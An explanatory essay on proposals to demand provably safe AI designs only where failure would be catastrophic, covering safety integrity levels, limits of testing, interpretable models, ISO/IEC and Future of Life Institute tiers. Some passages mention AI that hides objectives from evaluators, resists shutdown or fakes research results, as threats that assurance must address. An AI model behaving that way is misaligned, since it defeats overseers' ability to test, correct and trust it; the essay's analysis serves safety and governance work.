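# Requiring Assurable AI Only Where Failure Would Be Catastrophic

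## Why anyone would divide AI into two classes

Several researchers and policy groups have proposed using two kinds of artificial intelligence, depending on how much harm a failure could cause. A use is *high-stakes* if one or a few failures could cause catastrophic or irreversible harm, as in controlling a reactor or weapons. The rules would allow only systems that engineers can argue are safe from how they are built for these uses. The trained models that now write text, sort photographs and draft code would still be allowed elsewhere, under lighter rules. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, has set out one version as a series of tiers.

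Engineers who build aircraft, railways and chemical plants already sort systems by how much harm a failure would do, and they ask for more evidence as the harm grows. In the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee of US engineers and computer scientists reports that the safety standards of some industries already forbid certain uses of machine learning. The proposals would extend this practice to AI as a whole, and the main technical reason is that tests are limited in what they can show.

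### Assurance, assurable designs and trained models

*Assurance* is justified confidence, backed by evidence others can check, that a system meets a stated safety requirement. Suppose the owner of a nuclear plant claims that its shutdown system will stop the reactor whenever the coolant passes a set temperature. Analyses and test results can give assurance of this, as the owner's reputation cannot, if the regulator's staff can go through them and redo the parts they doubt.

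An *assurable design* is a system whose builders can argue its safety from its structure, by proof or analysis, and not from tests alone. The shutdown system is again a useful example because it can be tiny. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) point out in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that such a system can in principle consist of a few lines of code with no operating system. An engineer can follow every path through a program that short. A computer can also carry out *formal verification*, a machine-checked mathematical proof that the program satisfies its *specification*, the precise statement of what it must or must not do. Good workmanship alone does not make a system assurable. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation*, a paper from NASA's Langley Research Center, that formal verification is tractable only if designers shape the system for it from the start. If they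 don't, inspecting the finished system more closely cannot make up for it.

A *trained model* is a system, usually a neural network, that has learned its behaviour from data and whose behaviour nobody can currently derive by inspecting it. The large language model behind a chatbot is an example. Its developers adjust billions of numbers until its outputs score well on the training material, and nobody writes down what it should do in each case. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, states that today's complex models come with no safety guarantees for their predictions.

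Small neural networks complicate this contrast. Imagine one with a few hundred units that takes five sensor readings and picks one of five steering advisories for an aircraft. Although it learned its behaviour from data, a solver can treat it as a system of equations and check a property over the whole input range, for instance that it never advises a turn towards another aircraft closer than some set distance. If the property holds, the proof covers every reading the sensors can deliver, including those never encountered in flight tests. The network is assurable only for properties that someone has stated and proved, and is otherwise an ordinary trained model. The border between the classes therefore depends on the available evidence, and a rule requiring proof would admit this network even though a ban on neural networks would exclude it. The National Academies committee finds that methods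 for verifying networks have progressed but still need to scale, so for now the borderline cases are small networks.

### Failure targets and the limits of testing

No system is perfectly safe, so safety engineers call a system safe once its risk falls below what society tolerates. They treat risk as a combination of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is, so worse harms must be rarer. To keep the expected number of deaths the same, an accident that kills a thousand people must happen a thousand times less often than one that kills a single person.

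Civil aviation requires fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation (10⁻⁹ per hour). *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows why such a strict limit is reasonable. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flies so many hours over thirty years that even this rate leaves about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

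IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, turns the principle into four *safety integrity levels*, or SILs. For a safety function that works continuously, SIL 1 allows between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. Each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 allows between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸. The National Academies committee gives traffic lights as a possible SIL 1 system and an aircraft's electronic flight controls as a case for SIL 4.

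How much failure-free running would show that a system meets such a target? If every trial fails with the same probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n trials succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) begins its analysis with this model. The largest p that would still give a clean run at least one chance in twenty satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

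Statisticians call this the *rule of three*: n trials without a failure bound the failure rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. It works for hours as well as for trials. One failure during the run weakens the result, since the bound rises to about 4.7/n. Applied to the most lenient rate that each level allows, the rule gives these figures:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one unit |
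|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,000 years |

A fleet of a hundred test vehicles could collect the first figure in 3,000 hours each, or about four months of continuous running. No ordinary test programme could collect the last figure, and the strict end of SIL 4 needs ten times more. Butler and Finelli calculate an even stricter case, a flight system allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour mission. On average, a single unit would run for more than a million years before failing, and 10,000 units running together would need 114 years to produce one failure.

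A popular product accumulates operating hours quickly, since a million copies in constant use pass 300 million hours in under two weeks. For harms that people can survive and put right, those hours may be the best evidence there is. But they come after release, so if a single failure could kill thousands, collecting the evidence exposes the public to that risk. There are also few reactors and missile-warning systems, so their software accumulates hours slowly, and anyone who changes it has to restart the count because a repair can introduce a new fault.

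Most of the cleverer ways to reduce testing hours disappoint. One is to extrapolate from the rate at which testers find and repair bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted such a trend to experimental data on six programs. For one of them, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Another way is redundancy. If two components each fail once in 10,000 trials, and fail independently, both fail together only once in 100 million. But experiments with separately written programs found a much smaller gain than independence would give. Littlewood and Strigini explain that an input that is hard for one version is probably hard for the other.

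Accelerated testing works for some systems, but not for a flight controller that takes in ten inputs a second. A protective device that acts only on rare demands, and that engineers can test thousands of times a day, may reach a strict target in reasonable time. IEC 61508 has a separate scale for such devices, on which SIL 4 begins at one dangerous failure in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 demands without a dangerous failure would support that rate.

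Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument, which starts from what an observer believes before the test. An observer with no prior opinion who has watched a system run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours without failure. To justify expecting a million hours after testing for only a thousand, the observer must have more or less believed in the million before the test. At the top of the scale, confidence therefore has to come mainly from something other than watching the system run. This is the best technical reason for requiring a different kind of evidence only at that level, since tests can provide enough evidence at the lower levels.

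This arithmetic is only half of an argument for assurable designs. It applies to hand-written software as much as to neural networks, and it does not show that proof succeeds where testing fails. Littlewood and Strigini were doubtful about that in 1993, because a proof concerns a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. They thought that proof might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that it could not yet do so for any. In 2011 they found better tools for proof but still no records of how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. The people who work with IEC 61508 could not agree on what following its recommended practices entitles anyone to claim about a finished system.

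Unlike a clean test run, which is evidence for a low failure rate, a proof is evidence that a certain kind of fault is absent altogether. Littlewood and Strigini call this evidence for the "probability of perfection". A program with no such fault will still have none after 300 million hours. The proof or the specification may be wrong, but other people can examine both before anyone switches the system on.

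### When operation does not resemble the tests

The derivation behind the table implicitly assumes that operation resembles the tests. Littlewood and Strigini require test cases that are statistically representative of real use, and they add that a program's reliability can be defined only for a given environment. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with self-driving cars. A car that covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in probably fails less than once per million miles. (With 95% confidence, one can say only that it fails less than three times per million miles.) But if human drivers learn that such cars always yield and begin to cut in front of them, the test miles no longer represent the conditions the car faces.

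This assumption is harder to defend for trained models than for ordinary software. The National Academies committee explains that a learned model cannot be trusted on inputs outside the coverage of its training data, that engineers find it hard even to define that coverage when each input is an image or a laser scan, and that existing models are poor at recognising when they have left it. An attacker can also search for inputs that cause errors. Small changes to a picture of a school bus, invisible to a person, made a well-known network label it an ostrich. The committee also found that learned components do not yet meet the standards for safety-critical work, because the statistics behind them give too little weight to rare events. It compares the best accuracy on a standard image-recognition benchmark, 97%, with the error rate of 10⁻⁹ that safety engineers commonly expect, and concludes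 that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first measures accuracy per picture and the second measures failures of a whole system, which may survive many misread pictures. The gap is so large, though, that the committee's conclusion probably still holds.

The committee recommends using extra sensors, fault detection and fallbacks so that a system reaches the target even though its learned parts cannot. It does not recommend a ban. Its approach is closer to mixing the two kinds of AI than to keeping them apart. The committee considered physical systems such as vehicles, surgical robots and power grids, based on the state of knowledge at the end of 2024, and did not cover chatbots.

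A worse possibility is that the system behaves differently under test. In their May 2026 position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu argue that laws and guidelines increasingly expect evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and will not escape human control, but the evidence available is mostly from behavioural tests and *red-teaming*, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. A model that conceals an objective during evaluation produces the same test results as a model that never had one. More trials do not help, because the rule of three bounds the failure rate only under test conditions, and this model fails under other conditions.

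Seth and Sankarapu restrict their claim to high-consequence cases. They regard behavioural evidence as often adequate for bounded properties of moderate consequence, such as demographic bias or robustness to specified disturbances. Tests can also show that a dangerous capability is present, but they cannot establish that a hidden property is absent. This division is similar to the one the failure targets suggest, and because Seth and Sankarapu reach it by a different argument, it gives the proposals some independent support. That support is limited because the paper rests on an inventory of 21 governance instruments, only four of which they checked against the original legal texts, and because they favour a remedy other than assurable design. They want evaluators to look inside trained models, for example with simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, but concede that such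 methods are not yet mature enough to provide the evidence that tests cannot.

### The competitiveness objection

If testing is not enough for AI whose failure would be catastrophic, one response would be to require assurable designs for all AI. The usual argument against this is the *competitiveness objection*, that whoever gives up deep learning (the training of large neural networks) for assurable designs will be overtaken by those who do not.

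The objection holds even if no developer is greedy or reckless. Deep learning does best where nobody can write the specification. No engineer has a formal definition of a pedestrian, and when a deep network called AlexNet entered the main image-recognition benchmark in 2012, it dramatically outperformed every earlier method. The National Academies committee notes that designers want learned components in safety-critical systems for this reason, to cope with "open worlds" that nobody has mapped in advance. A developer who does without them builds a system that does less, and the loss affects other fields because almost all of them draw on general problem-solving ability. Dalrymple and colleagues, who themselves want guarantees, call technological innovation the greatest driver of economic growth and military capability. A country that renounced deep learning would fall behind in both, and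 its rivals would still build trained models. On this view, requiring all AI to be assurable would leave the people most worried about safety with the least say in how those models are built.

A demand for strong evidence might not survive competition, either. Seth and Sankarapu describe an "incentive gradient" in which haste to deploy, rivalry between states and the ease of some measurements all favour quick behavioural checks over slower, deeper ones. They infer this from the direction institutions have moved and do not claim to have proved the cause.

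Dividing AI into two classes promises to limit what a country gives up by requiring assurable AI. It could insist on assurable designs for reactor protection and the command of weapons and still use trained models in its laboratories, offices and factories, where most of the commercial gain presumably lies. It might not give up much even in the reserved fields. The New Lines Institute (2026), a policy institute, argues that the difficulty of fitting machine learning into safety-critical applications has already sharply limited its productive impact. If so, the rule would often forbid systems that careful operators would not have installed anyway. A rival that put an unassured model in charge of its own power grid would gain some efficiency but risk a blackout at home. Dalrymple and colleagues are more hopeful, and argue that AI with guarantees could plausibly remain competitive with AI without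 them, though this is a hope for a research programme and has not been demonstrated.

The promise of dividing AI into two classes depends on how much of what rivals compete over would require assurable AI. In office software, almost nothing would. In weapons and cyber operations, a failure could be catastrophic and an advantage could be decisive, so the objection still mostly applies.

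## What the proposals would restrict

How much AI a country would have to rebuild as assurable designs depends on what triggers the requirement. Some proposals define a *use-based tier*, a class of uses that must all meet the same safety requirement, and a system comes under the rule when somebody puts it to one of those uses. Others define a *capability-based tier*, which covers any system able to do certain things, whatever its owner does with it. Both are called "high-risk AI" and people often confuse them, but they restrict different products and burden different firms. A use-based rule mostly binds the hospital, railway or power plant that installs a system, while a capability-based rule binds the company that trains it, sometimes before training has begun.

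### Interpretable models for decisions about people

The best-known use-based argument is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), by Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. It concerns decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. Rudin calls a model a *black box* if people cannot follow how it works, because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. An *interpretable* model is one people can follow from input to output, such as a short list of rules or a table of points to add up.

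Many researchers were trying to make black boxes acceptable by fitting a second, simpler model to explain the first one's outputs. Rudin objected that such an explanation cannot be fully faithful, because a simpler model that matched the black box in every case could replace it. If the explanation matches in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the rest, and a judge who reads it cannot tell whether it is wrong in the case before her.

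Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts have used to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Its formula is a trade secret and, according to Rudin, uses more than 130 factors. She compared it with a rule list that a program called CORELS had learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise, it predicts no arrest. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS on the Broward data.

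Rudin argues that such a simple model can match the accuracy of more complex ones because many different kinds of model usually fit a noisy dataset about equally well. The more of these models there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple. She called it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least when each column of the data is already meaningful, as age and prior arrests are.

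The policy she drew from this is milder than her title. She proposed that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs as well. Her weaker alternative would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable methods were. Both versions would allow a black box that performs better to stay in use.

Dressel and Farid made a similar comparison in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018). They found that age and the number of prior convictions alone predict about as well as COMPAS, with both right roughly 65% of the time. Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, had already replied to them that its risk score uses six inputs, and that they had counted a long questionnaire that mostly serves other purposes. If so, the difference in complexity was smaller than Rudin's example suggests.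 But outsiders could not check the company's account, and that was half of Rudin's complaint.

A more basic reply is that people can validate a thing without understanding it. Alex John London, in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), pointed out that doctors have long prescribed drugs based on trials when nobody knew how the drugs worked. He feared that requiring interpretable models could leave patients with less accurate ones. He has a good case for decisions that affect one person at a time and whose errors show up in the records, since trials can measure moderate error rates quite well.

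Experiments with users also raise a problem for Rudin's argument. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Those who saw a small, transparent model were better at predicting its outputs, but they did not follow its good estimates any more closely. They were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because the extra detail overloaded them.

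Later work mostly supports her view on accuracy for data in tables. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Semenova, Rudin and Parr, found that simple and accurate models tend to exist for datasets on which many different algorithms perform about equally well. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning…* (2022), by Grinsztajn and colleagues, compared neural networks with collections of decision trees on tables of around 10,000 rows, and the trees usually performed better. Giving up deep learning therefore sacrifices little accuracy on such data, although nobody can read a collection of several hundred trees the way they can read the CORELS list. The evidence is weaker for images. Rudin's group built networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with stored examples, but *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021), by Hoffmann and colleagues,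 showed that such a network can match patches that look nothing alike to a person. No interpretable model writes text nearly as well as a large language model.

An interpretable model is not necessarily an assurable design, either. The rule list is wrong about a third of the time, and being able to read it doesn't make it more accurate. But a defence lawyer can read it to confirm that race is not an input, and can dispute the record if a clerk has miscounted the priors.

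### Limits on AI in protective systems

Engineers who build protective systems already work under a use-based rule. IEC 61508, the standard with the four safety integrity levels (SILs), lists artificial intelligence among its software techniques and marks it "not recommended" from SIL 2 upwards. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) attributes this to a concern that AI may make it harder to produce a system that meets its specification, behaves predictably and has a design engineers can verify and test. The paper describes the railway, process-industry and machinery standards as equally rigid, and reports that the nuclear and avionics standards ban AI at high integrity levels. The only exception it identifies is the standard for road vehicles, which did not mention AI and therefore allowed it.

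The existing standards do not reflect a considered policy on neural networks. The entry in IEC 61508 concerns AI as a means of correcting faults, and *AI at work* (2021) notes that the standard does not deal with the specifics of AI systems, let alone learning ones. The railway industry is now deciding more deliberately where to restrict AI. A working group plans to amend *Railway Applications*, a standard for railway software, to acknowledge the potential of machine learning in areas that are not safety-critical and to give examples. The amendment would also explain that the existing table of techniques is mainly for the architecture of safety-related functions and does not strictly apply to support tools.

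The most systematic attempt to sort these uses is *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, usually called TR 5469. It combines two scales. One is the *usage level*, which describes how the AI relates to the safety function, the part of a plant or machine that brings it to a safe state when something goes wrong.

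| Usage level | Where the AI sits | Can it, or the function developed with it, decide automatically? |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Inside a safety-relevant system | Yes |
| A2 | Inside a safety-relevant system, for instance for diagnostics | No |
| B1 | Only in the development of such a system, for instance as an offline tool | Yes |
| B2 | Only in the development of such a system | No |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | Not a criterion |
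| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of segregation and control of its behaviour | Not a criterion |

The other scale is the *technology class*, which records how far engineers can develop and review the AI with existing safety standards. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) summarise the classes in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces*. In class I, existing techniques are enough. In class II they cover only part of the work, and in class III engineers cannot use them to develop and review the system. A class I component can therefore go into a safety function under the ordinary rules. At usage level D the class matters much less, because the existing measures protect the plant whatever the AI does. The difficult cases are class II and class III components that make decisions inside the safety function. When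 engineers cannot show directly that a technology complies, ISO/IEC describe a longer route in which they select the properties the system needs and then derive acceptance criteria for each stage of building and running it.

The grid does not ban neural networks as a class, and a small network with a proved property might qualify if the standards came to accept such proofs. ISO/IEC also present the scheme only as "an example" of a classification, and engineers can consult a technical report of this kind but do not have to follow it.

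Flehmig and colleagues show what working at level D could look like. Their setting is a ship taking on compressed hydrogen, which burns at any concentration between 4% and 75% in air. If gas builds up to the lower limit in the closed space around the tank connection, a conventional logic controller runs an emergency shutdown that closes the valves and stops the pumps. Flehmig and colleagues add two trained models alongside this controller. One estimates the size of a leak from the first sensor readings, and the other forecasts how the cloud will spread, with a margin of error. The forecast takes seconds, whereas a physical simulation would take hours, so operators could use it to act before the shutdown becomes necessary. If the forecast is wrong, the shutdown still works. So far, the models have been applied only to an open dataset of hydrogen released in a test channel, where conditions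 are quite different from those on a ship.

Flehmig and colleagues put their system at level D. One could argue for level C, which ISO/IEC illustrate with an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, because the forecast is meant to do exactly that for the shutdown. An operator who trusts an optimistic forecast may also wait too long, leaving the shutdown as the only protection. The choice of level matters because level D rests on the claim that the AI has no effect on the safety function. If specialists can disagree about a case this simple, operators will have room to choose the level that suits them.

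Two specialists from the German accident insurers' research institute for occupational safety raised a different objection to the 2022 draft in the newsletter of KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work. Their article, *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, briefly argues that the usage levels ignore the actual risk of the whole system and its application. Under these levels, a network that stops a warehouse conveyor and one that shuts down a chemical reactor would both be A1. The specialists also found the technology classes close to circular, because the classes depend on compliance with safety standards, and the draft report exists because those standards do not address AI. They would have preferred to classify the technology by its own features, such as how fully a deep network can be described.

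The published wording still defines the usage levels by the AI's position, though ISO/IEC add that the environment, the degree of automation and the maturity of the technology are highly relevant to the classification. A safety engineer would probably answer that the integrity level already measures the risk, so the conveyor might need SIL 1 and the reactor SIL 3, and that the grid only adds what is specific to AI. That is a fair answer for someone who uses both the integrity level and the grid, but it means that the grid alone cannot separate the two classes of AI, because nothing in it identifies the catastrophic cases.

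A successor, technical specification TS 22440, will have more force. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards institute, describes the first part, which will contain requirements for engineers to apply together with the existing safety standards. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* proposes a second part with guidance. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will give examples of how to apply the specification, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development and knew of no finished standard on the matter.

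In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment and software that runs physical processes, such as the pumps of a waterworks. The agencies advise that AI such as large language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these settings. They accept other uses in a plant, such as predicting when a machine will need maintenance, but want operators to test the AI first, keep people responsible for its decisions and have a way to carry on when it fails. The guidance is voluntary and does not call for proof of any kind. Of the use-based proposals, it comes closest to naming the systems that the public now calls AI and specifying where they should not be used.

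### Tiers for autonomy, generality and intelligence

The most detailed capability-based scheme is the Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). Regulators would count how many of three properties a system has to a strong degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out tasks with many steps, or take complex actions in the world, without significant human oversight. It is strong in generality if it has a wide scope, including tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, and a significant ability to learn new ones. It is strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at whatever it does best or, for a general model, across a broad range of tasks.

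| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Qualitative guarantee: safety audits by national authorities, including red-teaming |
| RT2 | Strong in two | Registration with the national authority | Quantitative guarantee: an approved assessment that bounds the risk of major harm |
| RT3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Formal guarantee: certified formal verification that the system meets its specification |
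| RT4 | More than 10²⁷ operations in training, or 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited on the same terms |

AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, beats every human at its one task but is neither general nor autonomous, so the Institute puts it in RT1. The early language model GPT-3 is also in RT1 because it was general but not very competent. OpenAI's o3, which the Institute credited with human-level reasoning, is in RT2. The top tier instead depends only on computing power. A system running at the tier's second limit, on speed, for about 116 days would reach the first limit, 10²⁷ total operations.

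The specification for RT3 has to include cybersecurity, robustness to malicious use and an off-switch that nobody can remove. The Future of Life Institute also wants a mathematical proof that the system will never resist being turned off. The scheme first requires an assurable design at RT3. Verification currently works only for small networks, so RT3 would in practice ban every large trained model that is strong in all three respects. The Institute hopes that AI systems will soon write verifiable software that developers can deploy in place of such models.

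RT2 may be nearly as demanding, depending on how much risk regulators permit. The Institute cites the precedent of US nuclear plants, whose owners, it says, must show that the annual risk of a meltdown is below one in a million. By the rule of three, supporting that figure from operating history alone would take three million reactor-years without a meltdown. Plant owners instead estimate the risk by analysing the design component by component, and nobody has a comparable analysis of a large language model. A regulator who applied the nuclear standard literally would therefore keep large language models off the market at RT2, two tiers below the compute cap. If the limit were looser, a company might satisfy the regulator with test results, and RT2 would then not require an assurable design.

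The reasons for counting these three properties come from the physicist Anthony Aguirre. He co-founded the Institute, so his essay explains the scheme but gives it no independent support. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that combining all three makes people so effective and so different from existing software. A machine with all three could replace people wholesale, but people keep some control over a system that lacks one. A brilliant but narrow program cannot run a company, and a general adviser that takes no action needs someone to act on its advice. Aguirre adds that nobody can reliably predict which actions a trained model will choose, and this matters more as the model can do more without supervision.

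In *Engineering the future*, a later chapter of Keep the Future Human, Aguirre gives examples of relatively harmless systems with one strong property, such as an auction-bidding bot and the Go program AlphaGo. Systems with two are more useful but riskier, and he expects them to need major efforts to manage. If a system acts by itself, he wants a guarantee that limits its scope of action, by which he means a probability for an event and a reason to believe that probability. He thinks formal proof may supply the reason, but admits that it works today only for quite short programs and simple properties. He would keep the "Gate" closed for now to systems with all three properties, whereas RT3 in the Institute's table would let them through with a proof.

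Counting is attractive because a regulator could do it without forecasting every way people might use a model, but it gives each property the same weight and ignores what the system is intelligent about. The Institute lists MuZero, a program that learns board games and video games, as strong in both generality and intelligence, which puts it in RT2 with o3. A narrow model that designs dangerous viruses better than any expert would be strong only in intelligence, so it would fall in RT1 with AlphaFold, and its developer would not need permission to train it. Red-teamers might well catch the problem in the audit, but they could not tell from its tier that the model was dangerous.

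Timing is also a problem, because registration and the approval of safety plans come before training, when nobody yet knows how capable the model will be. A company would have to predict its own tier, and it has an interest in predicting a low one. Computing power is easier to know in advance, which is a practical reason to base at least one tier on it.

### Thresholds that move the burden of proof

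In their paper on guaranteed safe AI, Dalrymple and colleagues propose a threshold without tiers. Above some level of risk or capability, developers would have to show that a system is safe, and regulators would no longer have to show that it is dangerous before they could stop it. The developer's evidence would be a quantitative guarantee with three parts: a mathematical model of the world the system acts in, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a proof other people can check. In one version, a gatekeeper checks a trained model's actions against the world model, so the guarantee need not apply to the trained model itself.

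This proposal is only partly capability-based, because either risk or capability can trigger its requirements. A system with modest capabilities that controls a dam could pass a risk threshold without passing any capability threshold. For general-purpose models, however, the two tests are nearly the same, because nobody can list all the uses in advance and a regulator has to judge risk by what the model can do.

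Wasil and colleagues make a related proposal in *Affirmative Safety* (2024). Drawing on nuclear safety and other high-risk fields, they argue that the developer of a high-risk system should present a positive case that its activities keep certain risks below limits set by a regulator. Evaluations that found no dangerous behaviour would not be enough. The case could draw on the model's behaviour, internals and training. They also want evidence about the company, such as its information security, safety culture and readiness for emergencies.

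Most of this evidence concerns trained models, so the proposal does not begin by excluding them. It might require assurable architectures, which are safe by design, but only for models past a certain threshold. Even then, a regulator would have no reason to insist on a different architecture if a developer could make a convincing case for a trained model by inspecting its internals. Whether anyone can make such a case is an open technical question, and Seth and Sankarapu's doubts about the maturity of these inspection methods suggest that nobody can yet.

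### A marketing chatbot under both kinds of rule

Suppose a furniture company puts a chatbot on its website to write advertisements and recommend sofas. The chatbot runs on a frontier model, one of the most capable available, which the company rents from the model's developer. The worst it is likely to do in this job is offend customers or promise a discount that does not exist.

None of the use-based rules in this section would restrict the system. Rudin's rule applies to decisions about a person's liberty or health, and the system makes none. It plays no part in a safety function, so it falls outside the TR 5469 grid or, at most, into level D. CISA and its partners don't address it because it runs no physical process. The EU AI Act's high-risk class depends largely on use and would not normally include it either.

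Under the Future of Life Institute's scheme, the same chatbot belongs in at least RT2, because the model behind it is general and matches experts across a broad range of tasks. The developer must register before training and then submit an assessment that bounds the risk of major harm. If the model can also carry out long tasks with little supervision, as developers of frontier models now advertise, it is strong in generality, intelligence and autonomy and belongs in RT3, where the developer must prove that people can control it. The furniture company could reply that its chatbot has no tools and only answers questions. The Institute does not settle whether the tier depends on the product or the model inside it, because its definition of autonomy refers to a "system" and its definition of intelligence refers to a "model". The chatbot stays in RT2 if the tier depends on the product and moves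 to RT3 if it depends on the model. Either way, the scheme would prohibit the model if training took more than 10²⁷ operations.

The reverse case is a small trained network that only reads a few sensors and shuts down a reactor. A use-based rule puts it at the top, at usage level A1 and probably a high integrity level. Under the Institute's scheme it is not general, and a regulator might well consider its single action too simple to count as autonomy. It would then be in RT1 if it matches an expert at recognising a dangerous reading, and in RT0, which has no requirements, if it does not. The Institute presumably expects nuclear regulators to deal with such a system under their own rules, so the two kinds of tier could operate side by side. A government that adopted only one kind would miss either the reactor network or whatever else the chatbot's model can do.

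| Proposal | What triggers the requirement | Evidence demanded | The marketing chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin | A high-stakes decision about people, where an interpretable model performs as well | A model that people can follow | Unrestricted |
| ISO/IEC | The AI's position relative to a safety function, and how far existing standards cover it | Compliance with safety standards, or acceptance criteria for each stage | Outside the grid, or level D |
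| CISA and partners | Use in operational technology, above all for safety decisions | Testing, human oversight and a fallback | Outside the guidance |
| Future of Life Institute | The number of strong properties, or computing power | Audits, then a bound on risk, then formal verification | RT2 or RT3, and prohibited above the compute cap |
| Dalrymple and colleagues | A threshold of risk or capability | A quantitative guarantee with a checkable proof | Covered if its model passes the threshold |
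| Wasil and colleagues | High-risk development or deployment | A positive case that risks stay below set limits, and possibly a safe-by-design architecture | Covered if its model counts as high-risk |

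## Which failures count as catastrophic or irreversible

A use-based rule has to specify which uses it covers. Most people would call a reactor's shutdown system high-stakes and a sofa advertisement harmless, but many disputed uses fall in between, such as advice to patients or software that updates itself on millions of computers. To classify these, a regulator needs to know how large a loss must be for a use to be covered, and how many failures to add together when measuring that loss.

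### Low-stakes and high-stakes settings

Research on *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems do what their developers intend, offers a useful distinction between low and high stakes. Paul Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only the system's average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than its developer needs to collect new data and retrain it. If an online shop's recommender suggests the wrong shoes for a week, the shop loses little, and the developer can retrain the system on that week's sales. In a high-stakes setting, a few bad decisions can do serious damage before anyone can retrain the system.

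Christiano also states this formally, using ρ for the largest difference any single decision can make to the outcome and k for the number of decisions the system makes before its developer can retrain it on the results. Then ρk is roughly the most damage the system can do before a correction. The aim is for the system, over T decisions, to fall short of a perfectly aligned one by no more than some multiple of ρk√T. With a hundred times as many decisions, this bound on the total loss is only ten times larger, so the bound on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. The bound is useful only if ρk is small compared with everything at stake. Mathematicians can prove such bounds for simple ("convex") learning problems, but not for neural networks, and Christiano offers only an informal argument that these would behave similarly.

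Because k counts decisions rather than days, a more widely used system can do more damage before its developer corrects it. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions a day and its developer retrains it weekly. It gives seven million answers between corrections, so if the worst answer costs someone £1, the damage could reach £7 million.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, apply the distinction in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A *safety case* sets out a developer's reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Their safety case concerns an *agent*, an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps. The agent does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for instance by faking results. To discourage this, the developers train it through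 debate. Two AI debaters argue over an answer, a simulated human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. If honesty is the best strategy when both sides play well, training should push the agent towards honesty.

The safety case makes four claims: the agent has learned to play the debate game well, good play makes errors rare, continued training during use keeps them rare, and the remaining errors are tolerable in the setting where the agent is used. To support the last claim, the developers keep the agent in an offline datacentre, where it works for perhaps 12 hours on a question that would take people a week or two and sends back something like a research paper. The developers check the paper through further debates and reset the datacentre.

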